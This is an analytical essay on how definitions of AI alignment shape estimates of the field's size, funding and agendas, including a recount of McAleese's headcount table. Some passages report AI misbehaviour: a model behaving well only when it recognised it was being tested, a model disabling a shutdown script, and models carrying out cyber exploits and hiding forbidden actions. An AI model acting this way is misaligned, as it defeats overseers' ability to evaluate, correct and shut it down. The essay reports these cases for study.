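# How Definitions of Alignment Change Estimates of the Field's Size, Funding and Research Agendas

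## What the counts measure and which research is disputed

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Published estimates of how many people do this or closely related work range from almost nobody to a few thousand. Nguyen and Barnett wrote in *PSA* (2026) that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. A 2025 tally of organisations counted about 600 people in technical AI safety, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number of people who focus on the most important risks from advanced AI at a few thousand.

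Much of the gap comes from whom each estimate includes. Nguyen and Barnett mean people trying to work out how to align systems far beyond human ability. The tally of 600 covers technical staff at safety organisations, regardless of which danger they work on. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, also includes policy work.

### Alignment, safety and capabilities

Technical AI safety is a wider category than alignment because it covers technical work on preventing harm from AI, whatever the source of the harm. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what its user intended, but preventing this is safety work whether or not anyone calls it alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a programme for the whole category, with input from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. It describes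 the aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out policy research. Its priorities include methods for controlling highly capable AI, filters that keep child abuse material out of training data, and better screening of commercial DNA orders, which few people would call alignment research.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) gives three reasons why it works badly to treat this as the opposite of alignment research and sort every project into one category or the other. First, most machine learning research fits neither category, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to carry over to others. Ngo calls this applications research. Second, alignment researchers disagree about which effects of research are good. The harder someone thinks the alignment problem is, the more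 likely they are to regard most existing work as useless or even harmful. Third, research is hard to sort by its effects, since some projects fit both categories. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train it further. This makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently.

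In a much narrower sense, alignment concerns only superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms human experts at practically every cognitive task. The writer Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents and can safely get their main benefits, without losing control of AI in the process. Loss of control here means that AI systems acting against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. A stricter standard would also require that people could safely go on to build the most powerful AI possible. Training a chatbot to stop flattering its users is alignment research in the general sense, but it counts in the narrow sense only if the method, or something learned from it, helps with far stronger systems.

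Published counts often use "alignment" and "safety" interchangeably, partly for historical reasons. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about superintelligence that humans could not control. It presents alignment, control (constraining a model's harmful behaviour) and interpretability as branches of that concern. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many people still define the whole field by catastrophic harms from future systems. People who learned the subject that way have little reason to distinguish the two terms.

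The working definition of alignment has also loosened. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of Casper and Mindermann's document, notes that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists cannot yet tell what goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice researchers work on behaviour alone, and alignment comes to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." This definition is broad enough to overlap with robustness, which the same document defines as continuing to behave as intended under unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A researcher who hardens a chatbot against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its restrictions) is therefore working on both alignment and robustness.

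Some safety engineers object to grouping alignment with safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment measures confuse system requirements with safety properties, and that alignment is not even a subset of safety. A car that drives to the address its passenger gave has met a requirement, but it could still hit a cyclist on the way. The distinction is sound engineering, but people who count the AI field tend to treat alignment as one part of safety. The simpler, practical danger for their readers is mistaking the 600 for a count of alignment researchers, when it also includes people who test models for dangerous abilities and people who defend them against hackers. Nguyen and Barnett wrote their post after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was working directly on aligning superintelligence.

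### The three disputed areas

Interpretability, deep-learning science and evaluations cause most of the trouble when somebody has to draw a line around alignment research.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Ratnakar and Vats (2026) studied how a language model represents refusal and found a "safety axis" along which an experimenter can steer the model's refusals, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of a workshop on trustworthy language technology. Both attackers and defenders can use this finding. Some people would count such work as alignment because researchers have to look inside a model to learn its motives, which its outward behaviour does not reveal, while others would exclude it because, as Ngo points out, the same techniques can also draw more capable behaviour from the model.

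Even people who apply a narrow definition have difficulty excluding interpretability. Nguyen and Barnett's short list of alignment researchers includes the Alignment Research Center, a theory group. A commenter under *PSA* described the group's project as an ambitious, speculative version of interpretability, and could not see why it should count when work building on current interpretability methods does not.

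Deep-learning science asks why neural networks learn and generalise as they do. One puzzle is that some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Du and colleagues (2024), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compared models of different sizes and found that such a skill appears once the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, drops below a threshold, more or less regardless of size. The argument for counting this research as alignment work is that nobody can vouch for a system without understanding how training shaped it. One objection is that "understanding deep learning" covers too much. Ngo expects that most research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, will mainly produce better optimisers.

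A regulator could use Du and colleagues' threshold to anticipate a dangerous skill, and a company could use it to plan its next model. Checking who cites the work does not help either, because the same reference list contains the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power. Developers have relied on those laws to build larger models.

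Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably models complete software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours. Casper and Mindermann use this benchmark as an example and classify evaluations as risk assessment. One argument for counting evaluations as alignment research is that developers cannot fix a misaligned model until a test exposes the problem, and good measurement may be most of the work of alignment. Others may exclude evaluations because measuring a model does not change it, so the contribution is indirect. Nguyen and Barnett describe the contribution of capability evaluations this way.

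Whether a test counts as alignment research depends on what it measures. Kwa and colleagues measured only ability, and a high score does not show what the model would do with that ability. A test that detects a model concealing its aims from its developers is much closer to alignment on any definition. *Mind the Gap!* describes researchers who use benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as substitutes for ethical criteria, a practice that critics call "safetywashing".

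The disputes over all three areas are largely about how much researchers can learn about superintelligent models from today's. One commenter under *PSA*, who expects many current techniques and lessons to stay important as systems grow more powerful, counts interpretability and the science of generalisation as direct alignment work and estimates that a few hundred people do such work. Another commenter described, without fully endorsing it, the opposite view that what works on current systems reveals little about superintelligence and that today's easy successes depend on the model being weak. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement before superintelligent systems exist. Nguyen and Barnett say in a note added to their post that they have no strong view on exactly where to draw the line, and in their own list they say that research on understanding misalignment should perhaps count in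 part.

### Units of counting

Even after deciding what belongs in the field, people must choose what to count. They have counted organisations, researchers, papers, dollars and research agendas, and these counts can give quite different impressions of the same activity.

Organisations are the easiest to find, but a large one does several kinds of work at once. Nguyen and Barnett include only Google DeepMind's research on agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed agents reason and decide) and some of its research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the errors. The tally behind the 600 gives each organisation a single label and counts Anthropic's whole safety staff as working on interpretability. A list of organisations also misses people who work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 total of 1,100 technical and non-technical people, but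 suspects this is too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety.

Headcounts usually come in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount, so a professor who spends one day in five on safety counts as 0.2 FTE. The inputs are often guesses, because somebody has to decide what share of a researcher's week belongs to safety. Even the researcher may not have a clear answer, for example after designing a training method one day and checking it for deception the next.

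Anyone can recount public papers, but the total depends heavily on how the papers are classified. At the 2026 workshop that *From Interpretability to Control* covers, 8 of 41 papers fell under ethics and safety. Another 11 fell under explainability, up from 2 the year before, an increase the survey attributes to interpretability research. Counting both categories as safety research gives 19 papers instead of 8.

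Published items also vary in how much research they represent. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the output of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and warns that an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website. OpenAI also appears to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. Some work is never published. A commenter under *PSA* regretted that people who make commercial models more honest learn a good deal about supervising AI but do not publish it.

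Funding is easy to add up, but the same amount can buy very different amounts of research. Experiments on large models cost far more than theoretical work, so total spending can rise without any new researchers. One grant may also pay for both interpretability and policy work, in which case whoever is counting must split it between the two or assign it all to one.

A research agenda is a line of work with a shared method and a shared account of how it would reduce risk. Supporters of debate, for example, hope that people can supervise AI systems smarter than themselves if the systems expose each other's mistakes. Counting agendas shows how many different approaches the field is pursuing, but it is a poor measure of the field's size because an agenda counts once whether it has one theorist or a team of fifty.

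### Why people count the field

Many of these counts were made to find out how neglected the problem is, meaning how few people and how little money already go to it. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most there. The reasoning is that the first people to work on a problem take the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to those who come later. For the same purpose, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised an earlier estimate of 300 FTEs to 400. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, so Hilton's count differs in scope from a count of alignment researchers or of everyone in technical AI safety.

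80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people it counts as working on AI risk with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organisation, and concludes that AI risk is severely neglected. The comparison is crude because it sets a worldwide field against single organisations. Comparing whole fields would strengthen the conclusion, since environmental protection and public health employ far more people than those two bodies do.

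Other people count to criticise AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the companies' investment in safety roles with the money they spend on making their systems more powerful. Such comparisons are often given as a ratio of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers. Ngo considers some of these ratios very misleading, because so much machine learning research is applications research, which improves a narrow product and does little to advance AI in general. That objection applies less to Olson, who compares safety with capabilities inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

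## Rules for deciding what counts as alignment research

Anyone comparing the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers first needs a boundary rule for deciding which people, papers and grants count as alignment. The rule can be based on the researcher's goals, the work's probable effects, its content or method, the employer's label for it, or the threat it addresses. Each basis has merits but handles some kinds of work badly.

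### The researcher's goal

A commenter under *Defining alignment research* proposed the simplest rule, which defines alignment research as work mainly intended to make AI systems aligned, and capabilities research as work mainly intended to make them more capable. The commenter argued that researchers usually state their motives and can judge them far more easily than the long-term effects of their work. The commenter also wanted a definition that would persuade people to change jobs, so that someone who spends each day wondering how to train a more general AI would instead wonder whether such an AI, built by colleagues using standard methods, would turn out aligned.

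In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a rule based on a project's goal: it belongs to AI safety, a wider category than alignment, if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They recommend this as the best concept to have, but accept that many safety researchers talk about their field differently.

Ngo objected that the commenter's rule excludes people who only want to know how neural networks work, which describes many interpretability researchers. It also excludes the many people in agent foundations who are motivated by a similar curiosity about agency. Yet the rule includes someone who trains a frontier model in order to study alignment on it, and Ngo suspected that part of Anthropic's scaling team has this motive. The commenter accepted that pure curiosity produces basic science, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research.

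That answer is consistent but awkward. Ngo pointed out that somebody could read all the interpretability papers by Chris Olah, a pioneer of the subject, and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. Ngo also worried that funders who applied the rule would reward applicants for professing the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that funders should judge whether a proposal looks useful, whatever the applicant's intentions, and so accepted a different rule for grants.

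### Expected effects

People measuring how neglected alignment is have a good reason to classify research by its effects. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment wants to know how much existing work reduces the risk, regardless of why it was done. Ngo, however, thinks that "aligned" and "capable" describe AI systems well but research poorly, and has three objections to sorting projects this way.

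One reason not to define alignment research by its effects is that they are very hard to predict. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern everything on earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful, and alignment research already has this problem. Scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check, can catch misbehaviour, but it will probably also help developers produce better training data, since AI critics have found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated flawless. Techniques for extracting a model's hidden knowledge could help the model use it, such as whatever the protein-structure model AlphaFold has learned about protein folding. The Machine Intelligence Research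 Institute (MIRI) kept its work on agent foundations secret because it thought the results might advance AI capabilities.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky regards most existing alignment research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended research on language-model agents and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the comments under Ngo's post, Ngo said Olah had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment, while another commenter called Olah's work interesting but close to irrelevant, about as relevant as that of top capabilities researchers. Both were judging by effects, so an effects rule would place Olah either at the centre of the field or almost outside it, depending on who applied the rule.

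A count that divides AI research only into alignment and capabilities has no category for applications research, so it groups an engineer who tunes a shop's product recommendations with the people who train frontier models.

### Content and method

Ngo's own proposal classifies work by two features of the research itself. The first is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning research is aimed at improving a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares this to cybersecurity. Ideally every software engineer would build secure systems, but security takes different skills and usually suffers unless some team makes it the main priority. Worst-case research is difficult even on current models, because red-teamers can find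 only the rare misbehaviour they are skilled enough to provoke, and formally proving a model safe would need major research breakthroughs.

The second feature is scientific understanding. Ngo rejects "trying to scientifically understand deep learning" as too broad, because it would include most work on optimisers, and narrows the criterion to research on a model's cognition, meaning the processes inside it rather than its behaviour.

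The distinction comes from psychology. In the mid-1900s, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that science could study only what people and animals do. Noam Chomsky replied that learned responses to stimuli could not explain how people handle sentences they have never met, and field researchers such as Jane Goodall saw animals do things that reward and punishment alone could not explain. Ngo thinks machine learning is now where psychology was in the 1950s. Studying behaviour works well enough for narrow tasks, but a model that behaves consistently across many different tasks is hard to predict without some account of what is happening inside it.

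Combining the two features gives a grid with nine examples. The pessimistic case is a halfway step between the average and the worst.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

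Scaling means building larger models with more data and computing power. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. Concept-based interpretability looks for human concepts in a network's internal activity, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations that produce the model's behaviour. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner and capabilities research as work near the top-left, with a spectrum in between. Agent foundations is therefore the clearest example of alignment research, with mechanistic interpretability right beside it. Optimisation science is next to scaling. Evaluations are not among the nine examples.

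A count also needs a cut-off, and Ngo does not give one. If only the corner counts, one of the nine examples is alignment research. Including examples one step up or sideways from the corner raises the count to three, and including those two steps away raises it to six. Small judgments about placement, which Ngo calls subjective, can also affect the count. Ngo puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row because the best defences are fairly crude, even though researchers have studied it rigorously. Moving it down one row would put it as close to the corner as mechanistic interpretability.

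RLHF is hard to classify under this rule. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, which seems to count as alignment under the ordinary definition, but on the grid it is one step from scaling and three steps from agent foundations.

A reviewer of the post liked its direction but suggested different axes. The reviewer would replace cognition against behaviour with whether research explains a mechanism or only records what happens on the surface. A paper about a network's internals can still be superficial if it reports only that changing some parameter improves performance. The reviewer would also replace the worst case against the average with a distinction between robust and fragile methods. A fragile method is good enough if people can fix the system after each failure, but not if even one failure would be unacceptable. This distinction avoids having to define the range of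 situations the average covers, and it allows for rare failures with a systematic cause.

The reviewer added two more axes. Research should study people as well as AI, because people are confused about their own preferences and an AI has to be aligned to somebody. It should also be precise, though precision is not enough, since scaling laws are precise without explaining any mechanism. Requiring research to study both people and AI would change a count considerably. Most interpretability research studies only the network, so it would score lower here than on Ngo's grid, while a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and machines would score well.

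The commenter who prefers to classify research by its goals made a more practical objection, that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations would not matter much and might even do harm. Ngo agreed that a project's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible it is. That is sensible for choosing projects, but it makes the grid harder to use for counting them, because researchers also disagree about feasibility.

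### The employer's label

Labels are easy to collect because most organisations describe their teams publicly. The total of 1,100 people that 80,000 Hours cites depends on counting by label.

Labels can also be informative. Anthropic's *Alignment* team page describes people who train the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless, and who test whether it stays that way. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes a separate group that stress-tests what models can do, with attention to cybersecurity and national security. Someone who relied on these labels would separate tests of a model's honesty from tests of its hacking ability, as many researchers would anyway. But the alignment team also develops Claude's "persona" as an assistant, which some people would call product design.

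Counting organisations that have "safety" in their description works worst when a name changes. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) recounts. Such a count could drop the whole institute that year, including any researchers who continued the same projects.

### The threat

Nguyen and Barnett, who found almost nobody working directly on aligning superintelligence, classify work by the threat it addresses. This rule suits readers worried about losing control of such systems, who learn little from a total that includes people screening DNA orders. A commenter under Ngo's post recommended a similar test, whether the work tries to solve future alignment problems, because academics had started doing much more safety research. The same commenter conceded that researchers can use today's problems as stand-ins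 for future ones, which makes the rule hard to apply.

A threat rule has to assign each project to one danger, even when the researchers had no need to choose between two. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Google DeepMind, describes such a project. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The work was part of a pre-release audit of the product, and also practice for testing far more capable models that will recognise when people are watching.

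Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose restricting AI safety to catastrophes from future systems, and think people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. This is a good argument about what the field should welcome, but it is less useful for counting the people who work on one danger, which requires separating it from other dangers.

### Interpretability teams that changed their aims

For years, mechanistic interpretability aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Two prominent teams have moved away from that goal. One of them, Google DeepMind's, announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. It now chooses problems that matter for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as people across most tasks) turns out well. It measures progress on concrete tasks and tries the simplest methods first.

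The team explained that newer models behave in more interesting ways, and that most existing techniques struggle with long written reasoning and with models acting as agents. It was also disappointed with its results so far. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to read. Researchers made the autoencoders' approximation of this activity more accurate, but they could not say how much a smaller error was worth. The team learned more from a practical test. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but for the most part they did not. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

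Some of the team's newer work does not involve looking inside networks. In one investigation, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the task or accept the shutdown. When they rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team says in its essay that the new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, but that the question is unimportant and it does not particularly care what people call it.

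Anthropic's interpretability team also changed course. In late 2025 its publication site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, still introduced the team by saying that nobody really knows how language models work internally and that the team was striving to change that. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described the aim of fully understanding these mechanisms as the team's historical focus, and said that over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

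The team now works on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it has kept some basic science on how models think and generalise. Events at the company had much to do with this change. Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the causes needed investigating. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming less reliable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its thoughts than earlier Claude models could.

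Others still aim to understand networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends that goal and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful accounts of parts of networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers have misread the evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but ordinary design improvements raise the share to 99–100% with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents the larger argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds, the two teams turned away from the old goal just as it was becoming easier to reach.

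People disagree about whether the pragmatic turn brought these researchers closer to alignment. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay argued that planning for impact discourages the curiosity behind most great discoveries, and that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. The commenter also complained that large parts of the safety field no longer even try to solve misalignment, though they did not consider pragmatic interpretability the worst example. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. The change of aims would be a step away from alignment research on the first commenter's view, but could be a step towards it on the second's.

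### Three hard cases

The table applies the five rules to a paper on training dynamics, a test of whether a model can break into computer systems, and an interpretability team that has changed its aims in the way just described. "In" means the work counts as alignment research.

| Rule | Training-dynamics paper | Dangerous-capability test | Interpretability team after its change |
|---|---|---|---|
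| Researcher's goal | Depends on motives the paper may not mention | Out, because the aim is to learn what the model can do | In, more clearly than before |
| Expected effects | Unclear, since it helps both safety and capabilities | Depends on whether anyone acts on the result | In for those who trust near-term work |
| Content or method | Out if it only links training to performance | Hard to place | Partly in, and the answer varies by project |
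| Employer's label | Depends on where the authors work | Out at Anthropic, where another team does it | Same as before |
| Threat | Out, unless it addresses superintelligence | Out if the worry is human hackers, in if it is AI escaping control | In if today's models count as practice for later ones |

The paper by Du and colleagues on the training-loss threshold is typical of the first column of Ngo's grid. It relates training to performance without explaining what happens inside the network, so it belongs near optimisation science. A paper that traced how a particular mechanism forms during training would belong in the bottom row. Under this rule, a single verdict on all deep-learning science would therefore be wrong for some papers.

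The hacking test is hard to place because it measures the most a model can do when it tries, whereas Ngo's worst case is what a model might do when it thinks nobody will find out. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's goal rule, the test counts as safety research because its designers want to prevent harm, but that doesn't establish whether it is alignment research.

Of the three teams, the interpretability team best shows how two of the rules can give different results about which way a team moved. Under the goal rule, people who used to study networks to understand them are now more clearly trying to address misalignment. On Ngo's grid, searching for hidden misbehaviour brings the team nearer to the worst-case column, but reading written reasoning and rewriting prompts moves it up a row, away from the study of cognition. A headcount could therefore rise under one rule and fall under another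 even if nobody changed jobs.

The rule a counter uses often depends on the material available. Funders have proposals in which applicants state their goals, while someone counting papers usually has only the text, and someone working from company websites has little besides team names and descriptions. Two careful people can therefore draw different boundaries even if they agree on what alignment means.

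### Concept creep

Boundaries may also move over time because words change meaning. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this has happened to "safety". They take the term "concept creep" from psychology, where it describes the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to less severe things, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of things.

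They compare the word's meaning in safety science with how people now use it when talking about AI. They find that the concept has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. They think this expansion has had both benefits and drawbacks, and do not say whether the wider concept is better or worse. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes the older meaning. For decades, system safety engineers tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level, but governments and researchers now say that this is not enough for AI.

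This argument depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If AI safety began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as *Mind the Gap!* claims, then existential risk was there from the start and harm to wellbeing was added later. If the baseline is the engineers' concept of safety, both are later additions. Early writing on AI safety that covered injustice or wellbeing would be evidence against creep within the AI field, but it would not show that the engineers' concept had stayed the same.

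Another objection is that the technology changed while the concept of safety did not. Habli and McDermid (2024) write in *AI Safety* that AI exposes a wider range of harms, with moral, social and economic effects. If safety always meant keeping harm to a tolerable level, a machine that causes new harms gives safety engineers more work without changing the word's meaning. Comparing how people describe older technology could help distinguish the two explanations. If people now call a simple but unfair credit-scoring formula unsafe, when they once called it only unfair, the concept has widened. If they use the word that way only for AI, the new machines may explain the change.

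The meaning of "safety" seems to have widened in some circles and narrowed in others, so creep describes at most part of the change. In one case of narrowing, the British government refocused its institute on national security and crime when the institute's name changed. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that AI developers' safety frameworks, and the laws that build on them, mostly concern security, because they enforce limits that the developer has set and do not show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also see a tendency to define the field by future catastrophes, which is narrower than their own definition.

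The meaning of "alignment" may have drifted as well. Commenters under Ngo's post complained that companies had begun to call present-day models "aligned", a usage that many senior alignment researchers had avoided. One commenter traced it to OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code, and to the January 2022 release of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Such a shift could add people who make chatbots follow instructions more reliably to a count of alignment researchers, even if their work hadn't changed.

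## Headcounts of researchers

The figure of 1,100 people comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists the organisations Stephen McAleese could find that do technical AI safety research, lists those working on policy, governance and advocacy separately, and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. The totals are about 600 FTEs for technical work and 500 for the rest. Most estimates of the field's size give only a single number, but McAleese published every row of his table, so readers who would define the field differently can recalculate the total.

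### How McAleese built the list

McAleese found organisations through web searches, Gemini Deep Research (a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds) and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. He then visited each organisation's website and checked its team page, LinkedIn, its output and the people associated with it. He described each headcount as "an intuitive guess based on this information."

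For the large AI companies, he also used published research agendas and papers, and he tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they make up 90 of the roughly 600, or about 15%.

Each organisation has one row, with its founding year, its closing year if it has closed, and one of 17 categories. The non-technical table has the same layout and 45 rows, which add up to 489 FTEs. Its largest entries are the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40. McAleese has since raised the non-technical total in his text to 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the table still has 45 rows.

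He did not write down a rule for what to include in the 2025 list, and relied mostly on how organisations present themselves. For an earlier count in 2022, he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and excluded problems such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. When a commenter asked whether the new list covered only misalignment or any potentially catastrophic risk, he answered that the technical organisations work on a variety of risks, including misuse.

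### Recounting the table

The rows of McAleese's table add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three groups that closed in 2024, and both figures match his revised text. The foot of the table still shows 645, a leftover from the original version, whose rows added up to 649. That version listed Apart Research, a group known for its research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a commenter asked about this, McAleese said it was a mistake, and the table now gives it a single row of 30. He still writes of 70 organisations, although the table now has 69, 66 of them active.

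Adding up the active organisations by category gives the following.

| Category | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety research | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 |
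| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Theoretical safety research | 1 | 4 |
| Six categories with one organisation each | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 66 | 604 |

The six small categories are forecasting (5), monitoring of models' written reasoning (4), value learning (3), lock-in risk (2), provably safe AI (1) and brain-like AGI safety (1).

McAleese names miscellaneous research, language-model safety and interpretability as the three largest categories by both number of organisations and FTEs. This is correct for organisations, but evaluations have more FTEs than language-model safety because the three evaluation groups are large, with 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research.

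The same rows give very different totals when the boundary moves.

| What the count includes | FTEs | Share of all technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| All active technical organisations | 604 | 100% |
| All except evaluations | 504 | 83% |
| All except interpretability | 482 | 80% |
| All except interpretability and evaluations | 382 | 63% |
| As above, also without security, control, forecasting and lock-in | 343 | 57% |
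| Agent foundations and theoretical research only | 12 | 2% |

Excluding interpretability and evaluations from alignment research removes 222 people, more than a third of McAleese's count, but still leaves hundreds. To get down to a dozen, one would also have to exclude nearly everyone who experiments on current models.

The remaining 382 also include people who are not alignment researchers. Half of them are in the miscellaneous category, which McAleese describes as mostly empirical work on subjects such as scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks, along with groups that do too many things to fit anywhere else. Four of its entries (MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and Apart Research), with 78 FTEs in total, spend much of their effort training, housing or bringing together other researchers. A count of people who do research themselves would exclude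 some of these FTEs, but the table doesn't show how many.

### One category per organisation

McAleese assigns each organisation to one category, which makes the recount look more exact than it is. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are in interpretability, although the company also has a separate alignment team, so subtracting interpretability from the total removes that team too. The count for Google DeepMind includes its mechanistic interpretability team, but all 30 of the company's people are in the miscellaneous category, so the same subtraction leaves that team in the total.

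These two companies alone make the figure of 382 very uncertain. If none of Anthropic's 40 worked on interpretability, 422 people would remain after removing interpretability and evaluations. If all 40 did, and so did all 30 at Google DeepMind, 352 would remain. The actual number is presumably between these two.

The AI Security Institute's 50 technical staff are all counted under evaluations, although the institute also had an alignment team that worked on theory and scalable oversight. Apollo Research is also counted under evaluations, although part of its work is looking for models that conceal their aims.

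The table has no category for deep-learning science. Timaeus, with 8 FTEs, uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how networks change during training and how they generalise. McAleese puts it under interpretability. Readers therefore can't exclude deep-learning science from the count by removing a row, and if they remove interpretability, they also remove Timaeus. If Timaeus counted as theory, the last row of the table would rise from 12 people to 20.

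### Corrections from the people on the list

Some of the most useful criticism came from staff at the organisations McAleese counted. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, said that its entry of 10 was far too low and estimated 18 technical FTEs. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that its non-technical entry of 25 was too high, because the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of transformative AI, which would make the entry about 6. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety, might have overestimated in some cases, and could lower this one. The revised table still has both original figures.

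Other readers were surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating both companies, since they had grown quickly. He added that his approach could also miss employees who work on safety only some of the time and don't belong to any team he counted. A company may have many of them, and together they could add substantially to its FTEs.

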